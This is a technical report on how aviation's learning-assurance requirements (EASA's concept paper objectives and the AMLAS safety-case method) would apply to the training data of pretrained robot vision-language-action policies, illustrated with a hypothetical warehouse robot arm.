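# Learning assurance and training-data requirements from aviation applied to robot policies

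## Robot policies, their training data and why an assessor would ask about them

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses, and often a written instruction, into movements. Engineers used to write such programs by hand, mostly for machines that repeated one motion in a space kept clear of people. Many newer policies are neural networks, which learn their behaviour from recorded examples. The largest are trained on recordings that many laboratories and companies made for their own purposes, using many kinds of robot.

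Aviation regulators have been working out what would justify putting a trained network in an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for learning assurance, meaning planned actions which show that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Both include questions about whether the training data suit the task, whether they leave gaps, where they came from, and whether the test data are separate from them. A robot maker will soon find these questions hard to answer because of how robot policies are made.

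### How a robot learns from recordings

The training data consists of demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task, with sensor readings and commands at each moment. Usually a person steers the robot. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the common arrangement, teleoperation, in which a person uses controls connected to the robot to guide it through a task such as folding a shirt, while a computer logs the robot's state and the camera images. During training, the network receives one moment of the recording and predicts the next movements. The training process then compares the prediction with what the person did and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. Collecting demonstrations is expensive because every hour of data ties up a robot and a person, and Potter understands that only a fraction of what operators record ends up being useful.

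Written out, the procedure is short. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, give the quantity that training minimises as

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(\tau,l)\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right]$$

Here D is the set of demonstrations, τ is one demonstration, l is its instruction, and θ is the network's parameters. The term inside the sum is the log of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action a at time t, given everything the robot has sensed up to then. The loss measures only how probable the policy makes the demonstrators' actions, and it falls as they become more probable. It has no term for a rule such as keeping clear of people. The policy may learn to keep clear of people if the demonstrators did so, but it can't learn this from demonstrations in which nobody walked into view.

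A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy of this kind that takes camera images and text as input and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start with a backbone, a vision-language network pretrained mostly on images and text from the web, which can already connect the word "carton" with the look of a carton. They add an action head, a network that turns the backbone's internal features into motor commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that recent VLAs for handling objects normally output a chunk of several future movements at a time, which keeps small errors from accumulating.

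Developers also train policies on pooled demonstrations. Academic groups commonly use Open X-Embodiment, which holds about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 embodiments. An embodiment is a robot's physical form, meaning its arm, gripper, sensors and control interface. Because these robots have different joints and grippers, developers need a way to train on all of them at once. They may convert every robot's actions into one common format, or label each example with the robot or data set it came from. The result is a robot foundation model, a broadly trained policy that someone else can adapt to a particular use.

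Adapting a policy usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on a smaller data set for one robot or task. Some developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves from the results of its own attempts. RECAP, a method that Kadam and Parsa describe, combines demonstrations, the robot's unaided attempts and corrections by an expert, and gives the policy a measure of how much better than expected each action turned out. Its developers tried it on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. On the hardest of these, it more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

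### The scale of the data in 2026

The RT-1 policy (December 2022) learned from about 130,000 recorded episodes on 13 robots of a single type. By October 2024 the company Physical Intelligence was training its π0 model on about 10,000 hours of robot demonstrations, and LingBot-VLA reached about 20,000 hours in January 2026. Sets that anyone can download are smaller. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) offers over 3,500 hours from one type of two-armed robot, covering 195 tasks. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a total of a little over 11,000 hours from nine combined open data sets, some of them simulated.

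Most of the recent growth has come from recordings with no robot in them. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi's robotics team gathered over 100,000 hours of recordings from people using handheld grippers fitted with recording equipment, then about 10,000 hours mainly from robots. Another network wrote the text descriptions for the larger set in roughly two weeks, labelling about 300 hours of recordings per hour. That rate is relevant when an assessor asks who checked the labels.

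Others have gone further in the same direction. Generalist's *GEN-1*, a model from April 2026, learned from more than half a million hours of data recorded by wearable devices on people, and its pretraining used no robot data. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has an internal collection of a million hours of human demonstrations and released a tenth of it in November. The company Lightwheel had already put 100,000 hours of first-person video online, according to Paxton (2026) in *Ep#102*.

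The models have grown less evenly. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, and Kadam and Parsa also identify a newer group with fewer than one billion that runs on consumer graphics cards. At the other extreme, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, attached an action head to a frozen backbone of 552 billion parameters, so robot demonstrations changed only the action head.

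These totals deserve some caution because developers count in different units. A large share of the papers that Kadam and Parsa surveyed either described training data in units that cannot be compared (episodes, hours, clips) or gave no quantity. NVIDIA documents the later versions of its widely used GR00T model only in release notes, and the survey concludes that outsiders cannot check the data for those versions to the standard of a published paper. Anyone who wants evidence about training data may therefore struggle to establish even how much there is.

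### Why the local demonstrations are not enough

The demonstrations a robot maker records itself are few, they show the right robot, and the maker knows who made them. Documenting only these may not be enough, because the evidence suggests that much of the finished policy's behaviour comes from earlier training. When Generalist trained models on several tasks from scratch, they succeeded 19% of the time on average. GEN-0, the company's earlier pretrained model, reached 64% after fine-tuning and GEN-1 reached 99%, with about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 also included changes other than more pretraining, so the increase from 19% to 64% is a better measure of pretraining's effect.

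Pretraining also supplies behaviour that nobody demonstrated in the fine-tuning data. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a policy fine-tuned on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. When given a dustpan, the robot used it to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The developers could say only that "to the best of our knowledge" the pretraining data contain no dustpan used this way. They had to search descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes to look for similar ones. Other copies of the model, fine-tuned to put one block into one bowl, sometimes sorted blocks by colour.

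These results are impressive but awkward for an assessor. Generalist itself says of GEN-1 that such improvisation can sometimes be a liability. The example is limited evidence, since GEN-1.5 was only very lightly fine-tuned and the company found that improvisation weakens with further fine-tuning. Still, a maker who wants to argue that the local demonstrations mark the limits of what the robot will do would have to show this for the specific model being assessed.

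Good test results help make up for not knowing the training data, but only for conditions like those in the test. Yu and colleagues trained ScaleVLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 96.8% of trials that tested varied goals and 98.6% of trials that tested varied objects. When they ran the same policies, without retraining, on versions of these tasks with altered objects or surroundings, average success fell to 45.1%, and the best result among the smaller backbones in the comparison was 31.3%. A high score therefore means little until the assessor knows which conditions the training data and the test had in common.

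### Why ordinary software assurance does not reach a trained network

Assurance of conventional aircraft software depends on tracing. Engineers write down what the system must do, break this into more detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that implements it. They then test the code against the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. If the tests don't reach some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

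Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why requirements tracing and test coverage fail for neural networks. Suppose a robot's requirements include "shall not set a box down within half a metre of a person". In a hand-written controller, an assessor can ask to see the line of code that compares the distance with half a metre. A VLA instead has billions of numerical weights, and a person can't read any group of them as the half-metre rule, so the assessor can't trace the requirement to its implementation. Test coverage fails because every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore score 100%, so the score doesn't distinguish a thorough set of tests from a careless one.

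The developer can inspect the data from which the network learned its behaviour. These data fill part of the role that a written specification has in a conventional system, so it makes sense to set requirements for them and check that they are met. This evidence is indirect, because a network can learn the wrong thing from good data. EASA's definition of learning assurance therefore also calls for adequate performance, generalisation and robustness in the trained component. But if the data contain no people, an assessor has reason to doubt that the robot will follow the half-metre rule before anyone runs a test.

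The approach developed around components much smaller than a VLA. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one early American case, a compact network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. Collins could tell the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, the conditions in which the network would operate, how the company had collected and curated the data sets, and how it had trained and tested the network. Collins knew the network's whole history, but the history of a fine-tuned VLA is split among the maker of the backbone, the contributors to the pool, the developer of the foundation model and the firm that bought the robot.

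### Borrowed tests and an invented robot

EASA's concept papers and AMLAS do not bind robot makers. The concept papers are guidance for aviation applicants, written while the industry's own standards are still being prepared, and AMLAS is a voluntary method. The question is whether a robot maker that chose to apply their tests could pass them.

Suppose a company wants a mobile robot arm to move boxes in a parts store where people also walk. It downloads a VLA whose developers started with a backbone from a third organisation and pretrained the model on pooled demonstrations. The company's operators then steer the arm through the job to record 3,000 local demonstrations, and the company fine-tunes the model on them. This arrangement is not unusual. π0.5, a successor of π0, has been downloadable since September 2025, and *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry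 in a competition for simulated household robots, notes that π0.5 is still widely used as a base for fine-tuning.

If each local demonstration lasts 40 seconds, the company has recorded about 33 hours, equivalent to a third of one percent of the 10,000-hour pool. The arm moves boxes close to people, and its behaviour depends on the local recordings, the pool and the web data used to train the backbone. The company can find out almost anything an assessor might want to know about its own recordings, including who was steering, which shelves were full, whether the lights were on and how often a colleague stepped out from between the racks. For the pool, it has to rely on what other people wrote down, and for the web data it may have no list of what was included.

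The company must first learn what EASA and AMLAS call for. It must then define the store's working conditions, measure how well the data cover them, establish where the pooled demonstrations came from, argue that other robots' data represent its own arm, and deal with the backbone and any simulated data. Next, it must keep the test data independent, trace failures back to demonstrations, and assure any reinforcement learning. Alternatively, it could assure only a narrow safety function instead of the whole policy.

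## What EASA's learning-assurance process asks of data

The parts-store company would start with Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA has since proposed a third issue, but Issue 02 is still the latest finished version. EASA describes the aim of learning assurance there as confidence in "the intended behaviour of the AI-based system", with performance good enough for the use. Learning assurance also requires generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that are new to the model, and robustness, which means coping with disturbed or adverse inputs.

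EASA divides this aim into numbered objectives. DA objectives mostly concern requirements and architecture, DM objectives concern data management, and LM objectives concern the learning process. Most come with suggestions for how the applicant, the firm seeking approval, could satisfy them. In the running example, the applicant is the company that bought the robot.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a conventional system as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and the matching tests up the right. In a 2020 study, EASA and the company Daedalean adapted this diagram into a W for machine learning, and their *CoDANN II* (2021) reproduces it.

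The first half of the W runs down from requirements through data management to training, then up to verification of the trained model. The second half runs down again as engineers convert that model for the computer it will run on, then up as they test the finished component inside the larger system. A robot maker needs this second half too, because a policy trained in a data centre may have to run on a small computer in the robot's base, often after compression. EASA asks the applicant to repeat the evaluation on the test data after any such conversion.

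The process is less sequential than the drawing suggests. EASA expects developers to go back and collect more data or redefine the operating conditions in response to training results. It also warns that a correction made after a disappointing test may invalidate the test data, in which case the applicant needs a new test set.

### Requirements for the component, its conditions and its data

The applicant first writes down what the learned component must do (DA-02). EASA asks for safety, security, functional, operational and interface requirements, including one for detecting inputs unlike those the designers planned for. The half-metre rule from the parts store would be a safety requirement, and an engineer could write it before anyone had chosen a network.

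Under DA-03, the applicant declares the operational design domain (ODD), the ranges of conditions in which the learned component must work, and traces its parameters to the conditions declared for the whole system. Some parameters have no counterpart at system level because they concern the sensors, such as image brightness or blur from a vibrating camera. A range can be narrower than the system's. For instance, the store might stay open at night with half its lights off, while the company declares the policy fit for full lighting only. One range can also depend on another, so the company could allow 15-kilogram boxes on the lower shelves and only lighter ones above.

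The ODD matters more here than a list of working conditions would for hand-written software. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed third issue, explains that EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot link an output to a rule, but can show that the output occurred under conditions the developer had declared and prepared for.

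The applicant then writes the data quality requirements, or DQRs (DA-04). EASA names eight subjects that they must cover at least. In the parts store they would come to something like this:

- Relevance: the recordings show boxes, shelves and passing people, since those are what the robot will meet.
- Origin: the company can find out who recorded each demonstration, and where.
- Annotation: someone has set rules for the written instructions and for what counts as a good demonstration.
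- Format, accuracy and resolution: the cameras can resolve a hand at the distance where the arm must react to it, and the joint readings are accurate enough.
- Traceability: the company can follow a recording from the robot through every processing step to the training run.
- Protection from corruption: no file changes unnoticed in storage, processing or transmission.
- Completeness and representativeness: the recordings reach all the declared conditions, in suitable proportions.
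- Independence: the test data are separate from the data used in training.

EASA expects stricter data quality requirements (DQRs) for more critical components. If data comes from outside the applicant's company, the applicant may treat a later stage of the pipeline as the data's origin, as long as it explains how others managed the data up to that stage. The applicant would then not have to trace every pooled demonstration back to the laboratory where it was recorded, although someone would still need to know how the data was handled there.

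Experts in the application and the technology then review the requirements (DA-07). They check whether the ODD has the right parameters, ranges and dependencies. For the parts store, the reviewers should include somebody who works between the racks. Later work may reveal new requirements. For example, if training shows that the policy fails when dust covers the gripper camera, the applicant adds a requirement to clean the camera. EASA wants the applicant to pass these additions to the people doing the safety assessment (DA-08 and DA-09).

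### Collecting, labelling and preparing the data

Under DM-01 the applicant identifies sources and collects data to fit the ODD and the DQRs. This order is awkward for a robot foundation model because the laboratories behind the pool recorded their demonstrations before the parts store had an ODD. The company can only select from those recordings. If gaps remain, EASA allows the applicant to alter existing data, for instance by rotating or flipping images, or to add synthetic data. With robot data, flipping an image of a box without also mirroring the recorded movement teaches the arm to reach the wrong way.

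EASA's guidance on labelling (DM-02) also needs some adapting to fit robot demonstrations. EASA's example of laborious labelling is marking objects in images. In a demonstration, the main label for each moment is the operator's next movement, and the written instruction is another label. So the company has a labelling error whenever an operator fumbles a box or steers the arm too close to a colleague, even if every file is intact. EASA lets the applicant outsource labelling to a supplier, who must meet requirements the applicant sets. It also accepts automated labelling, so it does not rule out machine-written descriptions like Xiaomi's. Whoever relies on them would still need to show that they are accurate enough, perhaps by having people check a random sample.

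The applicant must then define and document how it prepares the data (DM-03 to DM-05). EASA's examples include harmonising units and timestamps, filling in missing values and dealing with outliers. For pooled demonstrations, preparation includes converting many robots' actions into one format. If one laboratory recorded an open gripper as 1 and another recorded a closed gripper as 1, merging their data without reconciling the two conventions can teach the policy to drop objects.

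Removing outliers deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. EASA includes errors from removing "presupposed outliers" among those an applicant should look for. Suppose an operator swerves and abandons a box because a colleague has stepped out from behind a rack. An automatic filter would probably delete the recording because it is unusually long, the path is odd and the task is unfinished. But it may be one of the few demonstrations of the behaviour that the half-metre rule requires.

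The last step before verification is allocation (DM-06), in which the applicant divides the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate versions during development, and a test set that it keeps separate.

### Completeness and representativeness

Throughout this work the applicant verifies the data against the requirements (DM-07). EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for performance on unseen data. To judge completeness, the applicant checks whether the data sets contain examples of everything declared in the requirements and the defined ODD. EASA describes representative data as "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The part in brackets shows that conditions should appear in the proportions expected in use, which need not be equal despite the word "uniformly".

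Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose a person steps into the arm's path in one of every thousand box moves. A perfectly representative set of 3,000 demonstrations would contain about three such events, far too few to learn from. The company could stage 300 more to make the data more complete, but people would then step out about a hundred times as often in the recordings as in the store. A reasonable solution is to oversample the rare event in training, test the policy separately with and without people in the arm's path, and weight the two results by how often each situation occurs. The company needs to know that frequency first, so someone should count people in the aisles before the robot arrives.

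EASA acknowledges this difficulty, and lists the lack of reliable information about how often things happen in the ODD among the main obstacles to assessing completeness. It draws on MLEAP, a research project it commissioned, which found that the assessment needs several methods, chosen case by case, and usually a good deal of expert judgement. EASA suggests some techniques, such as counting the data points in each cell of a grid laid over the ODD. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods to use for objectives connected with the ODD. Applicants can therefore choose a measure that makes their data look better. To limit this, EASA asks them to set the requirements for a representativeness test before they choose the test.

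Verification also covers accuracy, traceability and independence. Two of the errors EASA lists under accuracy apply to the running example. One is bias from collecting data from a single source, which is a risk here because a handful of operators made all 3,000 demonstrations in one building. The other comes from using different cameras in development and in operation. Adding pooled data to fix the first problem tends to introduce the second, because much of the pool was recorded with other people's cameras.

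### Training and the generalisation bound

Before training, the applicant records choices such as the model type, the loss function, and the performance it expects on each data set (LM-02). It must also confirm that the system will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do. A robot that updated its policy every night from the day's work would fail this requirement, however good its data.

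During training, the applicant keeps the training curves and validation results (LM-05). It must also show that it can reproduce the training process (LM-07) and analyse how much the result changes when the training data change slightly (LM-11). The company could analyse its own fine-tuning this way by repeating it with some demonstrations left out, but it could not repeat the pretraining of a model it downloaded.

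The hardest request is LM-04, for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model may perform in operation than it did in development. EASA defines the gap for a model *f* trained on the data set $D_{train}$ as

$$G(f, D_{train}) = \lVert E_{out}(f, m) - E_{in}(f, D_{train}, m) \rVert$$

Here $E_{in}$ is the error on the training data, $E_{out}$ is the error to expect in operation, and *m* is the way of measuring errors. A bound then takes the form

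$$P(G(f, D_{train}) < \varepsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

The gap is smaller than a tolerance ε with a probability greater than 1 − δ. The probability is taken over random samples of training data, since a different sample would have produced a different model.

Statistical learning theory offers ways of calculating ε from the amount of data and the complexity of the model. EASA's example uses the VC dimension, $d_{vc}$, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This is the largest number of inputs for which a family of models could produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The formula is

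$$G(f, D_{train}) < \sqrt{\frac{d_{vc}\,\log\left(2|D_{train}|/d_{vc}\right) + \log(1/\delta)}{|D_{train}|}}$$

where $|D_{train}|$ is the number of training examples. More data tighten the bound and a more complex model loosens it.

The result is useless for a VLA. The VC dimension of a deep network is at least of the order of its number of weights, which is about 3 billion at the lower end for most recent VLAs. A 10,000-hour pool recorded at 30 frames a second contains about 1.1 billion camera frames. Even if every frame counts as a separate example, there are fewer examples than the VC dimension, so the logarithm in the formula turns negative and the theory provides no bound. To bring the gap down to 0.01, the developer would need some 370 trillion frames, or about 3.5 billion hours of recording. Even that estimate is too low, because the theory assumes independent examples and neighbouring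 frames are nearly identical.

Many large networks generalise well, even though the bound is too loose to show it. EASA concedes that bounds for large models are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It mentions compressing the model as one way to tighten them, and allows that sharper bounds may be found in future.

### A bound from test data alone

In the meantime EASA accepts bounds obtained during testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity. The applicant treats the finished policy as a sealed box, runs it many times and counts failures. If the trials are independent and the policy stays fixed, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed failure rate $\hat{p}$ is far from the true rate *p*:

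$$P(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose the company wants to know the failure rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. It sets ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05, then solves for the number of trials *n*. The answer is ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 trials, regardless of the size of the network. At 40 seconds each, they would take about 205 hours, roughly six times as long as all the local demonstrations together.

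Hoeffding's inequality holds for any failure rate, so it requires more trials than are necessary for a very reliable robot. If the robot never fails, 299 trials are enough to show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. But 1% is a poor standard for a rule about people, because an arm that encounters a person 100 times a day would be allowed an average of one breach a day. To show with the same confidence that the arm breaks the half-metre rule in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, the company would need about 300,000 encounters in a row without a breach. At 40 seconds each, that is more than four months of testing around the clock.

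Independent trials are hard to arrange. Each trial has to be a whole attempt at the task, because the arm's movements determine what its cameras see next, and one early mistake can spoil the rest of the attempt. Even then, a thousand attempts with the same box on the same afternoon are not a thousand independent trials of work in the store. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions from which the company drew its trials. The company therefore doesn't have to consider how many parameters the network has, but it still has to show that its test data are representative.

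### The other tests and the closing check

Besides measuring the failure rate, the applicant tests the model against each requirement (LM-10), checks that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt its behaviour anywhere in the ODD (LM-12), and tries adverse and deliberately difficult inputs, including some from outside the ODD (LM-13). For the arm, these inputs might include images from a camera knocked slightly out of alignment, or images of a worker carrying a sheet of cardboard that hides most of their body.

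In the last step (DM-08), the applicant returns to the data and checks again that it identified the inputs correctly, that the ODD still makes sense, that all three data sets meet their requirements, and that the test data cover the whole ODD. EASA places this check late because the applicant can complete it only after verifying the model on its final hardware. By then, the tests may have exposed a condition missing from the ODD. If reflective tape on the boxes turned out to interfere with the cameras, the company would have to add it to the ODD and extend the data, or keep such boxes out of the robot's area.

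The table applies these steps to the parts store, assuming that the company does everything in its power and that "training data" means everything the policy learned from.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Component requirements and ODD (DA-02, DA-03) | Met | The company knows the store and can write both before training. |
| Data quality requirements (DA-04) | Partly met | It can write them for all the data, but the pool's contributors never worked to them. |
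| Collection and labelling (DM-01, DM-02) | Partly met | The local demonstrations follow the ODD; the pool and the web data do not. |
| Preparation (DM-03 to DM-05) | Partly met | It can document its own processing, but not everything done upstream. |
| Allocation (DM-06) | Partly met | It can hold back local test data, but cannot search web data that it has never seen. |
| Data verification (DM-07) | Not met | It can check 33 hours of recordings and little of what came before them. |
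| Bound from model complexity (LM-04) | Not met | The network is far too large for the data. |
| Bound from test data (LM-04) | Met | About 18,400 independent trials fix the failure rate to within 0.01. |
| Closing check (DM-08) | Partly met | The test data can cover the ODD, but the training data remain largely unchecked. |

Most of the entries marked "partly met" would become "met" if an assessor counted only the 3,000 local demonstrations as training data. EASA has separate provisions for reused models, but in Generalist's experiments pretraining supplied behaviour that nobody had demonstrated locally, which is a reason to count the pretraining data too.

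### Which applications EASA would accept

Aviation assigns each piece of software or hardware a development assurance level according to the harm its failure could cause, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures that have no effect on safety. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, EASA initially limits its guidance to level D, or to the corresponding levels for air traffic systems. One of its main reasons is that generalisation bounds are difficult to establish. For supervised learning, in which every example has a label, the industry's draft standard goes no higher than level C, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies writing the standard.

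Fine-tuning on demonstrations is supervised learning, since the operator's movement is the label. The backbone is harder to classify, because much of its training consisted of predicting parts of unlabelled web text. Criticality is probably the bigger obstacle. On aviation's scale, a failure that could seriously injure a few people counts as hazardous and calls for level B. A policy controlling an arm strong enough to break a colleague's wrist would then be over the limit for either kind of learning, unless something else, such as a separate device that stops the arm, prevented the injury. The comparison is rough, since robot makers grade hazards on their own scales.

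Issue 02 also limits the autonomy of the systems it covers to Levels 1 and 2. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes Level 1 systems as assisting people and Level 2 systems as acting under human oversight. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The parts-store robot would fall into Level 3 if it moved boxes unsupervised. The people walking past would not count as supervisors, because they are there to fetch parts. The company could appoint a supervisor to keep the robot in Level 2, but EASA warns in the same paper that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A supervisor watching a dozen arms on a screen could hardly stop one of them in the half second before it hit somebody.

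### The rules at the end of 2026

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and presents them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Among these, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, so the concept paper's terms now have counterparts in law. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, specialists at the training company CAE describe the proposal's requirements as high-level and independent of any particular technology.

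The first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had still not responded to the comments in September, and a second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

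SAE International and EUROCAE are late with their joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which is meant to supply much of the practical detail that EASA leaves open. A first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the two bodies planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the responsible working group, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only supervised models that do not change in service. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

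Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, from June 2026, comes closest to covering the parts-store robot. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments were open until 12 August, and the download page still calls the document a proposal. A mefby post reports that it explicitly brings large language models into scope and opens the way to off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful performance evaluation. The post also says that the required assurance level could be reduced by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A company replacing forklifts in a crowded store might want to argue for a similar reduction, and it would need accident records for the forklifts as well as test results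 for the robot.

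## What AMLAS asks of data and how its argument is built

EASA gives applicants a list of objectives to work through. Under AMLAS, a developer instead starts from something that could go wrong, such as the robot arm hitting somebody, and argues that the learned component keeps the risk acceptably low, using evidence about the data as part of the argument.

### The six stages

AMLAS has six stages, each of which ends with a written part of the safety case (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021).

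1. Scoping: the developer decides which of the whole robot's safety requirements the learned component must satisfy. If a separate device can also stop the arm, the policy may carry less of the burden.
2. Safety requirements: the developer turns these into requirements that someone can measure on a trained model.
3. Data management: the developer specifies, collects and checks the data.
4. Model learning: the developer trains candidate models, compares them on internal test data and records the reasons for each choice.
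5. Verification: people sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have not seen, or prove some of its properties mathematically.
6. Deployment: engineers install the model in the robot, test the two together, and set up monitoring for conditions that would undermine the earlier assumptions.

A failure at any stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. Someone must analyse the hazards of the whole robot before stage 1, because AMLAS takes the resulting safety requirements as given. The York programme behind AMLAS has separate guidance for whole systems, called SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE as sitting above AMLAS.

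AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, so it suits fine-tuning on demonstrations better than it suits the backbone. The journal version of the method, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), mainly addresses traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning.

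### What the data-management stage requires

The developer begins stage 3 with the measurable safety requirements and derives data requirements from them. These must cover four properties.

A relevance requirement sets how closely the data must match the conditions of use. For a car, Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring images taken from camera positions representative of those on the finished vehicle. The parts-store company could set the same requirement for images from its gripper camera.

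Completeness is how much of the expected variation the data must cover. In one of the guidance's examples, a system has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, for a total of 16,856 combinations. A systematic check would reveal any missing combinations, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems will have such gaps, but they require the developer to explain why the gaps are not a problem.

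Accuracy concerns both measurements and labels. The guidance cites a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by adjudication rather than majority vote. Balance is the distribution of examples across classes and features. The guidance's example of imbalance is a model for predicting kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients.

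The developer then writes a report justifying the data requirements and assembles three data sets: development data, internal test data and verification data. The people who collect the verification data should look for realistic ways to make the model fail, without telling the developers what they find. A generation log records the decisions made in collecting, processing and adding to the data. Finally, the developer checks all three sets against the requirements and writes up the results.

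Under two notes in the AMLAS guidance, a developer may use data from a system similar but not identical to the intended one, provided the log states the compromise and explains why the data are still valid, and may reuse existing data sets with a rationale for how they carry over to the new setting. More generally, where data fall short of a requirement, the developer must justify the discrepancy. AMLAS therefore doesn't exclude pooled demonstrations recorded by others, but the company would have to know enough about them to write the justification.

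### From a struck hand to a data set

AMLAS provides argument templates in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of diagramming claims, the reasoning that divides them into smaller claims, and the evidence that supports them. The top claim in the data template is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. It is supported by two smaller claims, that the data requirements are adequate and that the data meet them. The developer divides the second claim by data property and attaches the validation results to each part.

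The main safety argument links the hazard to the requirements and the requirements to the verification results. The data argument supports this argument by giving the assessor more reason to trust the model that produced those results. Hawkins and colleagues say that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements.

For the parts store, one branch could look like this:

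| Level | What the company writes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The arm strikes a person reaching into a shelf. | Hazard analysis of the whole robot |
| System requirement | The robot shall keep its gripper and load at least half a metre from a person reaching into a shelf. | Hazard analysis of the whole robot |
| Requirement on the policy | While a person's hand is in the shelf, the policy shall command no movement that brings the gripper or load within half a metre of it. | Scoping argument |
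| Measurable requirement | The policy shall break this rule in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, whatever the person is wearing and with up to half the forearm out of view. | Expert review, then verification results |
| Data requirement: completeness | Demonstrations shall show people reaching in from three directions, at three shelf heights, with bare arms, sleeves or gloves, and with none, a quarter or half of the forearm out of view. | Justification report |
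| Data requirement: accuracy | In every such demonstration, the operator shall keep the half-metre distance. | Justification report |
| Evidence | A count of demonstrations for each of the 81 combinations, and the smallest distance measured in each recording. | Validation results |

If the company stages 300 such demonstrations, it will have fewer than four for each combination. That coverage is sparse, but an assessor can see exactly how sparse, and the company can record more. The company would still need the same 300,000 or so encounters without a breach to verify the measurable requirement. If it can't run that many, it will be tempted to rely more on its data argument, which is weak for a pretrained policy.

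### Where the branch breaks for a pretrained policy

The most serious gap in the argument is at the claim that the data meet the requirements. That claim covers all the data used in development, but the company counted only its own demonstrations. The company doesn't know how many of the pooled demonstrations show a hand near the arm, or from which side. Some of them may train the policy to do the wrong thing. If a researcher tidied the objects by hand while the robot kept working, the recording would present continuing as the correct action. Training on a few hundred careful local demonstrations might correct this, but the count of 81 combinations is not evidence that it did.

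For some policies, the company would find it hard to defend leaving out the web data on the grounds that the backbone is a finished part, even on a narrow reading of "development data". According to Li and colleagues, the developers of RT-2, an influential early VLA, represented robot actions as text and trained the model on web data and demonstrations together.

The claim that the data requirements are adequate is also harder to justify. The usual argument is that data meeting the requirements would make it possible to train a suitable model. But the company starts with a downloaded policy, so it must also consider what that policy has already learned and whether fine-tuning will remove it. AMLAS has notes on reused data sets but no corresponding activity for reused models.

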